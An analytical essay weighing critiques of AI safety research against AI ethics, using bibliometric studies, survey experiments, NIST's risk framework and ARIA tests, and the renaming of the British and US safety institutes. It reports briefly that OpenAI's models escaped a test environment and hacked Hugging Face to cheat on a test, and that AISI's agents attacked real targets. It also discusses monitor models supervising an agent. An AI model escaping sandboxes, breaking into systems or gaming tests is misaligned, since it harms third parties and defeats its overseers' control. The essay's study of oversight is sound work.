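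Ahmed gives no figures for that last comparison, although the third step of the argument depends on it. Many movements also build institutions and try to win over journalists, and Ahmed says the community used existing institutions as they were designed to be used. The study is better evidence of how these ideas spread than of whether they are wrong.

The community's isolation worries some people who share its concerns. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers may have lost some of academia's strengths by building a separate intellectual world. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) responds to Ahmed's findings by proposing that researchers be required to publish their research materials and disclose red-teaming results. Outsiders could then check the community's work more easily, though they would still have little say in what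 it studies.

Computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres made a harsher argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They used the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and traced them to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, they believe these ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system meant to do almost anything. They say that presenting this race as a safety project lets companies describe themselves as protectors of humanity while they sell unsafe products and gain power.

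An idea's origins can help explain its blind spots, but they don't show that it is false. The label also covers people who want opposite things, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt the development of advanced AI, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up. Gebru and Torres have a stronger argument that does not depend on eugenics. They argue that nobody can properly test a system with no stated purpose, so developers should build systems with a defined scope. Dobbe objects to general-purpose AI on similar grounds.

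### What safety papers study

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) tested part of the charge on 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used language models to classify each title and abstract, then checked samples with another model and by hand. Safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total, overtaking ethics papers in 2025.

| | Safety papers (2,182) | Ethics papers (4,226) |
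|---|---|---|
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Include studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

Only eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro see this as a sign that the field's idea of humanity leaves some people out. But they defined safety narrowly, as work on problems such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control, and they counted most research on social bias as ethics. Their definitions therefore partly explain the gap in the table's last row. The differences in method are harder to explain that way, and they support the claim that safety researchers mostly study models and seldom study people.

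The count gives less support to the idea that fear of catastrophe determines what safety researchers work on. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers (1.3%) were mainly about controlling AI systems, deception by models, tests of dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most of the others were about interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model), red teaming or alignment training. Developers do some of their work on severe risks outside academic conferences, so the true share is probably higher.

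Silva and Oduro find more direct evidence about who decides which harms count in the companies' safety frameworks. Most of these set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not for discrimination, so a model can treat Black tenants worse than white ones without triggering any of the safeguards. Under NVIDIA's framework, however, an ethics committee reviews "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's framework covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Companies can therefore include such harms in their frameworks, and the others chose not to, though they may deal with discrimination under other policies.

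### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, approach the same problem from safety engineering. They start with Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr separated the engineers' job of estimating how much harm a technology is likely to do from society's job of deciding, through its representatives and regulators, how much to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He regarded it as a sign of autocracy when experts also decided how much harm was acceptable.

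No public body has agreed on a comparable limit for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies have set their own instead. They call this "safety revisionism" because developers keep the vocabulary of safety engineering but change its meaning.

| Term | Meaning in established fields | Meaning in AI, according to Khlaaf and Myers West |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing a system from harming people or its surroundings | Aligning a model with human intentions, or limiting its capabilities |
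| Safety case | Evidence that a system meets a limit set beforehand, for a particular use | In Google DeepMind's framework, a way to set the target itself |
| Red teaming | A staged attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond | Probing a model for harmful outputs |

The loss of precision matters most for weapons. Under a widely used engineering standard, a safety function at the highest level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and one at the lowest level up to once in ten. A claim that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" has no such failure limit. Khlaaf and Myers West add that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design, since a test of vehicles in general would prove very little. Yet the US defence department set up Task Force Lima to evaluate general-purpose models by their capabilities, then replaced it with a unit for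 rapid experimentation.

Their complaint about missing limits is convincing, and companies can't answer it by testing models more thoroughly. They are less persuasive when they blame the field of AI safety for the military's haste, because defence officials had their own reasons to want the technology. They also treat the idea of models acting against their operators' wishes as speculation, which was more plausible in early 2025 than it is now, after AISI's agents attacked real targets.

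In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) apply the charge to two recent events. They think much of the public debate treats risk as an "objective property" of models, even though people choose which risks to name and measure. In June 2026, the US government issued an export control order that led Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials cited a possible way around the safeguards against cyberattacks, but Anthropic disputed this. The government later lifted the restrictions without setting out a clear process or standard of evidence. Public discussion was mostly about what the models could do, and Anthropic responded with a scale for rating breaches of safeguards.

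A few weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find material that would help them cheat on a test. News reports described a "rogue" agent, but an independent investigation found that several human decisions about the test had contributed to the incident. The investigation's scope excluded governance. OpenAI also acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed an agent from the experiment using the internet in May.

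The Hugging Face case supports Domino and Weedon's view that a story about a rogue model can draw attention away from the people who set up the test. The model still matters, since different models behaved very differently in AISI's identical scenarios. The export order also complicates the argument, because the government overruled the company. Treating risk as a property of the model therefore gave power to officials, who didn't have to explain how they had used it.

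### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often add that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Some prominent people do consider the future threat more serious, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who has said this of the prospect of AI replacing humans as the most intelligent beings, compared with bias and discrimination.

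Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants were randomly assigned to groups. Some read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

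The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings of immediate harms, compared with reading no headlines. If the distraction claim is right, the numbers should be negative. The last column gives the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

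| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1–5) | First | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| The same | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
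| Impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are in the direction opposite to the distraction claim. The exception was a drop in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The drop did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one from each category. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

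*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes, more cautiously, says in a University of Zurich press release only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones. The experiments measured people's answers after one short set of headlines, and someone can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten. But a foundation with £10 million can't give the full amount to both, and a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings has to divide those days between them. Stable public concern therefore doesn't show what happens to money or legislation.

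Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assessed the institutional version of the claim one premise at a time in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. For each supposed effect of talk about extinction, they asked whether the effect exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

The first premise is that such talk increases hype and investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains this better. The second is that such talk lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation. The researchers reply that executives were already powerful and that companies in other industries, such as tobacco, usually play down the risks of their products. The third is that companies steer debate towards the future, but the researchers found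 little evidence of this. Google, for example, took an image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. The last is that politicians concentrate on future AI. The researchers cite a counterexample in California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

Swoboda and colleagues also question whether these effects would be a distraction, since concern about one risk can increase concern about others. They concede some trade-offs are possible but find the argument "largely unsupported". One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

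Some of their evidence is out of date. Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risk in 2025, and Domino and Weedon report that warnings from the heads of leading AI companies dominated public debate in September 2026. A more basic problem is that a steady or rising trend can't rule out distraction from present harms. Funding for work on present harms could rise from £10 million to £12 million while funding for extreme risks triples, but it might have risen to £15 million without the talk of extinction.

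Silva and Oduro's data have the same limit, but they rule out the simplest form of crowding out. Ethics papers grew from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and from 4.6% to 6.0% of all papers, while safety papers multiplied. Research on race stayed between 5% and 7% of ethics papers throughout.

### How safety researchers answer

The most direct reply is that a speaker's motives don't refute an argument. A company that profits from saying its model is dangerous may still be right, and only evidence can settle whether it is. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), an answer to the *Nature* editorial, adds the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to study extreme risks, but it leaves open who estimates the probability and who decides when it is low enough. Motives matter more when outsiders can't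 check the evidence, which is still common in AI.

Safety researchers also point out that many of them want binding rules on companies. Anderljung and colleagues proposed enforceable standards and possibly licences, and the Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models. Neither proposal is self-regulation. Still, a licence can protect a large company from smaller rivals that can't afford to comply, and a strict law on weapons may do nothing for a tenant whom a model has unfairly rejected. Whether a rule shifts power depends on what it requires and who enforces it.

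A third reply is that losing control of AI would itself be a loss of public power. Voters can replace a government, and a court can order a company to stop using an AI system, but these remedies work only while people can still stop the system. Anyone who cares how power is distributed therefore has a reason to support research on control. The critics can accept this and still object that control by a developer is not control by the public. Even if a developer fully solved the technical problem and its model obeyed it, somebody would still have to decide whom the developer must obey.

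*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines a definition that would narrow the dispute by counting research as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Research on wrongful refusals of benefits would then belong to the field as much as research on biological weapons does. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that this definition conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about AI safety. The definition would change budgets only if funders and companies used it to decide what to fund.

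### Which parts can be tested

The claim about funding is testable in principle. Researchers could classify grants by the harm they address and follow individual scientists over time to see whether new money for extreme risks drew them away from work on present harms. The sudden end of the FTX Future Fund offers a natural experiment. If its grants had been pulling people away from work on present harms, some of those who lost their funding should have gone back to it.

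To test the claim about law, researchers could compare how much time legislators spent on discrimination, labour and privacy before and after extreme risks became prominent in 2023. They could then check whether the change differed between places where extreme risks gained a lot of prominence and places where they gained little. They could also repeat Hoes and Gilardi's experiment with legislative staff and ask them to divide a fixed budget among different risks.

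If companies decide which harms count, we would expect people outside the companies to choose differently. A randomly selected public panel could hear evidence from both sides and write its own list of harms that should stop a release. If its list closely matched the companies' frameworks, the charge would be much weaker. If the panel put wrongful refusals or discrimination near the top, critics would have evidence that the companies' choices differ from the public's. Neither result would show which list was right, because that depends on how much weight people give to a rare catastrophe compared with frequent smaller harms, which no experiment can determine.

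## Attempts to join AI ethics and catastrophic-risk research

People who disagree about which AI harms matter most may still need the same things, such as tests that predict what happens when a system is in use and staff who can stop it when it goes wrong. Some researchers have therefore tried to join AI ethics, which mostly studies present harms and injustice, with AI safety, by which they mostly mean technical work on keeping advanced systems under control.

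### How far apart the fields are

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They chose 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model removed papers that matched a keyword but were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Roytburg and Miller classed papers with only safety keywords as safety, those with only ethics keywords as ethics, and the 609 with both as mixed.

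Roytburg and Miller linked researchers who had written a paper together and measured homophily, the share of links that join people in the same category. If two groups of similar size chose co-authors at random, homophily would be about 50%. They found 83.1%. But this figure matches their separate results for each field only if the calculation excludes researchers with a mixed record, who made up 51% of the network and are the most likely to connect the two fields.

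The paper's abstract also reports that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the detailed results are about authors rather than papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so nearly all of this concentration would exist without any divide. Only 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other through five or fewer links, compared with 21.5% after shuffling, which is better evidence of a divide.

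The labels are rough. "Scalable oversight" is a safety keyword and "human-in-the-loop" is an ethics keyword, so two papers on the same problem can end up in different fields because of their vocabulary. Roytburg and Miller also excluded preprints, partly because they aren't peer-reviewed, although safety researchers publish much of their work that way.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score about 3,500 papers, including preprints, on how far each engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas.

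| | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Engage little or not at all with the other field | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Set the two fields' concerns side by side | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Combine them | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Reject the other field's approach | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The scores are approximate, because the researchers' judgements agreed only moderately with the model's until they had read its explanations. Many papers also have no need to discuss the other field. Still, only 59 papers in the collection combined the two fields, and none of those dealt with making models robust against attack, although about a fifth of the papers that stayed within one field did.

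### What researchers would do differently

Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, objected that AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit both present and future dangers. "Only" is too strong, since correcting the benefits chatbot's savings limit would prevent harm by purely technical means. Their proposal is easier to defend as a change in what safety researchers study. At a Stanford workshop in November 2023, Lazar called for deep technical work and an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

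*Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports that the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell used a result from technical safety research to argue for including more people. He and Simon Zhuang had proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that optimises only some of what its user values will eventually sacrifice the rest. Hadfield-Menell applied the same mathematics to a group whose members each value something different.

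Suppose the benefits office spends 60 staff hours a week on online claims and 40 on telephone claims. If a scheduling system's only goal is to shorten the online queue, it will keep moving staff hours to online claims until nobody answers the telephone, and telephone claimants will lose a service they had. Others at the workshop pointed out that the proof assumes the things people value are independent. If a shorter online queue also meant fewer telephone calls, both groups might gain.

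The argument implies that developers should ask more people what a system is for. Anthropic had tried this with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, by inviting about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model. A model trained on the public's principles performed as well as one trained on the company's and showed slightly less bias on a benchmark. But some workshop participants worried that keeping only widely supported principles would favour majorities, and questioned whether a private company should run such a process.

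*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) makes 15 proposals based on discussions at another 2023 workshop. Its fourteen contributors came from organisations including the Future of Life Institute and the AI & Democracy Foundation. They want researchers who explain a model's internal workings to check whether the explanations help people make better decisions. They also want investigators to decide before an accident what records they will need. Most of the proposals add social questions to existing safety research, so ethics researchers would have less to change.

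One of the contributors, David Krueger, argues in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* that better alignment won't remove the incentive to cut corners. Companies have little reason to release a model that does nothing useful, but as alignment improves, the model becomes profitable before it becomes trustworthy. Krueger calls the stage in between the "ditch of danger". He imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, so the owner would keep all the profit from a risk shared by everybody. If companies made 100,000 independent decisions like this, the chance of disaster would be nearly 10%.

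This thought experiment identifies a problem that technical success could make worse, though it doesn't show how often companies face such a choice. Krueger wants more technical research that helps governments and other institutions control AI. He thinks AI ethics researchers have useful expertise here, and that his own field barely understands their work.

McDermid and colleagues would connect the fields through engineering. They want people who test general models to describe the failures they find in a form that engineers can apply to a particular use. For example, a tester might report that a model does worse when conditions differ from those it was trained on. A team building a self-driving car would then ask whether German road signs differ enough from French ones to put the car on a dangerous path. McDermid and colleagues also outline a safety case with linked arguments about ethics,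 the whole system and the model. They admit that translating general failures into specific hazards is still an open research problem.

Another way to connect the fields is to show that present harms make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) calls something a "risk factor" if it raises the chance of an existential catastrophe or weakens people's ability to respond. For instance, governments that believe they are in an AI arms race may cooperate less and take fewer precautions, which could make war more likely. On this account, safety researchers would have a reason to study surveillance and corporate power even if they did not assume that AI will become more capable than people.

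Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer this as a hypothesis and don't estimate the size of the effect. In their argument, present harms also matter only for what they might lead to. Refusing housing support to forty households a week probably has no effect on the risk of human extinction, but an ethics researcher would say it still matters.

### One problem, studied together

Both fields study how people can reliably supervise AI. The online shop's refund agent, for example, needs a member of staff to approve any refund over £200. If it sends 400 requests a day and a proper check takes six minutes, one reviewer can check 80 in an eight-hour day. If ten of the 400 are wrong and she chooses which to check at random, she will catch two of the ten on average.

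Safety researchers could add a second model, a monitor, that ranks the requests by how suspicious they look. If seven of the wrong requests are among the top 80, and a proper check always exposes an error, the reviewer now catches seven. But the monitor may be built on the same model as the agent and fail to detect the same false stories from customers. McDermid and colleagues call such a shared weakness a common mode failure, and recommend checking whether two supposedly separate safeguards were trained on the same data.

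An ethics researcher would also ask about the 73 honest customers whose refunds are delayed. If 39 of the 390 honest requests came from people writing in a second language, and the monitor flagged 36 of them, over 90% of these customers would have to wait, compared with about 11% of other honest customers. The monitor's score of seven out of ten would not show this difference.

Research on organisations also raises the question of whether the reviewer will continue to have six minutes for each request. If the agent starts sending 4,000 requests a day, she can check only 2% of them at that pace. Krueger expects human review to become extremely expensive as AI gets faster, so the manager will be tempted to raise the £200 limit. Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety staff, rewards for habitual critics and a serious review after every near miss. In the shop, someone other than the sales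 manager could be given the power to slow the agent down.

One trial can combine these ideas. The shop could plant known errors among the real requests and vary the reviewer's workload and whether she has the monitor's help. It would record how many errors she catches, how long each group of honest customers waits, and what managers do when she asks for more time. Curtis and colleagues favour a similar standard, whether a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. Someone would still have to decide how many delayed refunds are acceptable to prevent one error.

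### Doubts from both sides

Critics of AI safety can reasonably suspect that the field will adopt the word "sociotechnical" without changing its priorities. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data, safety papers were about twice as likely as ethics papers to put the two fields' concerns side by side without addressing their disagreements. They suggest this may reflect recent calls for a sociotechnical approach. They did not include "sociotechnical AI safety" as a separate category in their study because they found the term's practical meaning unclear.

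The agenda by Curtis and colleagues gives the critics another reason for doubt, because its contributors dropped proposals that involved no new research, such as creating public institutions or changing how companies are structured. Leaving these out makes sense for a research agenda, but people who see AI harm as a question of power would consider them the most important remedies. Silva and Oduro's finding that safety researchers seldom study people also supports the critics' doubt.

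Safety researchers make the opposite complaint, that ethics researchers give advice too vague to implement or test. Roytburg and Miller call this the "scoping argument". An engineer told to make a model more just or inclusive may not know what to change, and nobody can show afterwards that the attempt failed. Some of the Stanford participants saw a danger in the usual answer, turning such ideas into formulas. They thought researchers had done this too early with intersectionality, the study of how disadvantages such as racism and sexism combine, and had lost much of its meaning.

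The complaint is fair about some recommendations, but advice can be precise without becoming a formula. Almost any consultation would satisfy "Consult the people affected." A benefits office could instead make a promise that anyone could check, such as watching 20 claimants use its chatbot and delaying the launch until it has fixed every misunderstanding that changed a decision.

Roytburg and Miller suggest shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat groups fairly. Such a benchmark could expose conflicts between the two aims. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier findings that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. A shared benchmark with fixed inputs would still leave out users and institutions.

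Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn against forcing the fields together. Separate groups can pursue different ideas, and a compromise may weaken both. They recommend cooperating on particular problems, such as what an evaluation can prove or how several AI systems might fail together, while stating disagreements about values openly.

### Institutional reform and resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept a central belief from each side. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology and so limit how fast that transformation happens. Narayanan and Kapoor developed part of this position in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI with electricity and the internet.

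Some people expect a superintelligent system to cure most diseases quickly, while others reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues use this example to argue that researchers should treat slow trials as a problem to work on, and ask whether drug testing could become faster without becoming less safe. They have founded a research organisation, STABL, to study such obstacles and AI's effects on jobs and institutions.

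They treat alignment as one of many defences and want resilience to become central to managing risk. Resilience here means society's ability to limit damage and recover when a model or its safeguards fail. In the refund example, that would include being able to reverse wrong payments and run the shop without the agent for a week.

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence, but it is attracting attention and money. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year and that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience. But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the risks.

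People in both older traditions could object to this programme. Kapoor and colleagues consider self-driving cars safer than human drivers, and they use resistance to them as an example of protecting the status quo at the expense of progress. Critics who want communities to be able to refuse a technology would ask who decides what counts as progress.

Safety researchers who expect AI to take over its own development soon would reply that institutional reform may come too late. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of such a takeover seriously and plan to test it by repeatedly giving AI agents long, open-ended research projects. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. If later agents succeed, AI research will have one fewer human bottleneck, though hospitals and courts could still take years to adapt.

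## How official frameworks took up the sociotechnical view

The institutional reform that Kapoor and colleagues want depends partly on governments, and by early 2024 the US and British governments had adopted the language of sociotechnical research. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called AI systems "inherently socio-technical" in its January 2023 risk management framework, *AI RMF 1.0*. A year later, Britain's new AI Safety Institute wrote that governing advanced AI would require "sociotechnical infrastructure".

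In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a policy brief for Data & Society, Chen and Metcalf complain that the word "sociotechnical" has come to mean very different things. Some official documents left it undefined, and some technologists used it to dismiss social problems that they didn't consider an engineer's job. They argue that officials who take the idea seriously can't treat a developer's responsibility as ending when the product goes on sale. One way to judge an official document, then, is to ask whether it gives anyone a task that testing the model would not already cover.

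### What organisations do under the NIST framework

According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, NIST drew up the framework over 18 months with more than 240 organisations. Its central part, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), lists 72 outcomes under four functions. "Govern" covers policies, responsibilities and organisational culture. "Map" covers describing the system's purpose, its setting and the people it may affect, then deciding whether to go ahead. "Measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "manage" covers how the organisation responds to the risks it finds.

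| Function | Outcomes | An outcome that depends on people or the institution | An outcome that technical work could largely meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | Define who oversees the system and in what role | Keep an inventory of AI systems |
| Map | 18 | Document the users, their expectations and the norms of the setting | State what kind of model the system uses |
| Measure | 22 | Let users and affected communities report problems and appeal | Evaluate security, privacy and fairness |
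| Manage | 13 | Give someone the means and the responsibility to switch the system off | Monitor pre-trained models |

An organisation that followed the third column properly would avoid much of the trouble in the benefits office. Staff would have to write down who uses the chatbot, so they would have a reason to notice when claimants started using it without an adviser. They would have to define how caseworkers check its drafts, so a manager could not quietly drop the checks. Under the manage function, they would also consider alternatives that don't use AI, which engineers caught in the solutionism trap overlook.

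NIST describes every characteristic of trustworthy AI, including safety and fairness, as a "socio-technical system attribute", but this view can narrow in practice. The outcome for fairness only calls for the organisation to evaluate fairness and bias, as identified in the map function, and document the results. Evaluators will look at how the office using the system treats claimants if the mapping was thorough, but they can just run a benchmark and record the score if it was superficial.

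The framework is voluntary, and organisations may pick the outcomes that suit them. Each organisation also sets its own risk tolerance and consults affected communities only "as necessary" under that tolerance. A supplier could therefore follow the framework without speaking to any claimants. Canada's directive on automated decisions, by contrast, requires departments to complete an assessment.

NIST is now revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That threatens an outcome on the diversity of the teams that make decisions about risk, and perhaps one on environmental impact. Most of the outcomes in the table's third column mention none of these subjects, so NIST could follow the instruction without changing them.

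### Testing chatbots with people

NIST's most direct attempt to turn the idea into a test is its programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing. Model testing uses fixed prompts to check what an application can do. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it for ordinary purposes and then answer questions about it.

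*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that its pilot covered seven applications from five organisations. Testers used chatbots to plan a trip or a meal, or to learn about a television series without finding out how it ends. These harmless tasks stood in for more serious ones. For example, a chatbot that gives away a plot twist might also give away private or dangerous information.

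Specialists read 508 of the resulting conversations and labelled the problems they saw. NIST combined their labels with the testers' own answers into a score from 0 to 10, where a higher number means a greater risk that the application is not valid or reliable. NIST (2025) gives three examples:

| | Application A (travel) | Application B (television) | Application C (meals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
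| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The columns can't be compared with one another because each has a different application and task. In the first two, the application looked safer under the fixed prompts than when people used it, as a sociotechnical researcher would expect. In the third, it looked less safe under the fixed prompts. Those prompts made awkward requests about meals, including one for hamburgers "the more raw, the better" and a question about adding cheese, while field testers chose their own meals and apparently ran into fewer difficulties. A model test can therefore find faults that ordinary users seldom meet, including some that would matter a great deal to someone with an allergy.

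Application B shows what the testers' answers can add. They reported no spoilers, which gave it a risk score of zero, but its scores for unhelpfulness, incompleteness and dissatisfaction were all 5 out of 10. The chatbot may have avoided spoilers partly by telling people too little, which a test for spoilers alone would have counted as a success.

The overall score also depends on how NIST combines the three levels. In all three examples, it equals the worst of them. If NIST had averaged them, application C would have scored 4.16 and application A 1.99. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, call this structure a measurement tree. Each branch summarises the results below it, so a reader can trace a bad score to its source and see which rule produced it. They acknowledge that the choice of rule can change the result. They also consider the trees better for describing a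 system than for comparing systems, because the trees don't yet have an advanced way of showing uncertainty.

Even the labels were uncertain. In the uncalibrated data, specialists were asked 741 times whether an application had broken its rules. They said yes 185 times, said no 445 times, and couldn't tell the other 111 times (15%). Those conversations were about hamburgers and television, and judging whether a chatbot has given bad advice about housing law would probably be harder.

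ARIA covers the capability and human interaction layers that Weidinger and colleagues described, but its pilot did not include an institution. A field test of the benefits chatbot could have revealed that people misread the question about living alone, but not that a manager had told caseworkers to stop reading the files. Regulators also cannot rely on the score, because NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using the programme for oversight or certification.

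The programme has continued on a modest scale. When it began, about 20 people were due to contribute, none of them full-time, according to Technical.ly. NIST had planned to add risks and scenarios in spring 2025, but the report on the first pilot came out only that November. NIST's *Search Publications by* author page lists a September 2026 manual on planning ARIA-style evaluations, so NIST is still developing the method.

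In October 2024, as part of ARIA, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a conference in Virginia and found 139 new ways to break them. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says the findings stayed unpublished, reportedly for political reasons.

NIST has also started a more traditional test, the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models' performance on exclusive data, according to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. The first areas are quantum science, genomics and public safety, as Bennet (2026) reports in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*.

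### Two institutes change their names

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and its early plans included testing for effects on society as well as dangerous abilities. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

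The institute kept testing models with users, and the harms it stopped studying were mainly those to do with discrimination. In 2025 its researchers and university colleagues published experiments, on a scale few universities could afford, in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed politics with 19 models to find out what makes a model persuasive. The institute has also had to examine its own organisation, because its staff's decisions about internet access and monitoring contributed to the 2026 incident in which agents attacked real targets.

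The American institute began inside NIST at about the same time, with a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups to advise it. NIST expected ARIA's results to inform the institute's work, and thought the consortium might help run similar evaluations at scale. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

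The vocabulary changed again in 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announces an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence", and its headline refers to an era of "super intelligence". The change probably explains the wording of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request on 24 November for comments on a draft document by 22 February. NIST attributes the request to "CAISSI", presumably CAISI under the new terminology.

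The centre no longer has "safety" in its name, but its draft concerns uplift, which nobody can measure by testing a model alone. The centre is therefore asking for advice on a kind of evaluation that sociotechnical researchers have long recommended.

### Where the frameworks tell people to act

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University compares where several official frameworks direct people to reduce risk.

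| Framework | Where it directs action |
|---|---|
| Companies' voluntary commitments to the White House (2023) | Advanced models, through red teaming, information sharing and protection of the weights |
| President Biden's order on AI (2023, since revoked) | Largely "dual-use foundation models", through reporting and technical guidelines |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models and high-risk AI systems |
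| EU Digital Services Act | Large platforms and search engines, including how people use them |
| US guidance for federal agencies (2024, reissued in 2025) | Particular uses of AI by an agency |
| NIST framework | Several levels, from the data and model to the setting |

The essay's main complaint is that officials increasingly focused on the model, even where their own documents took a broader view. After the 2023 framework, NIST and the US institute worked mostly on technical guidance, such as advice on how developers should manage the misuse of powerful models. When the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, they relied mainly on standard industry benchmarks for biology, cyberattacks and software engineering.

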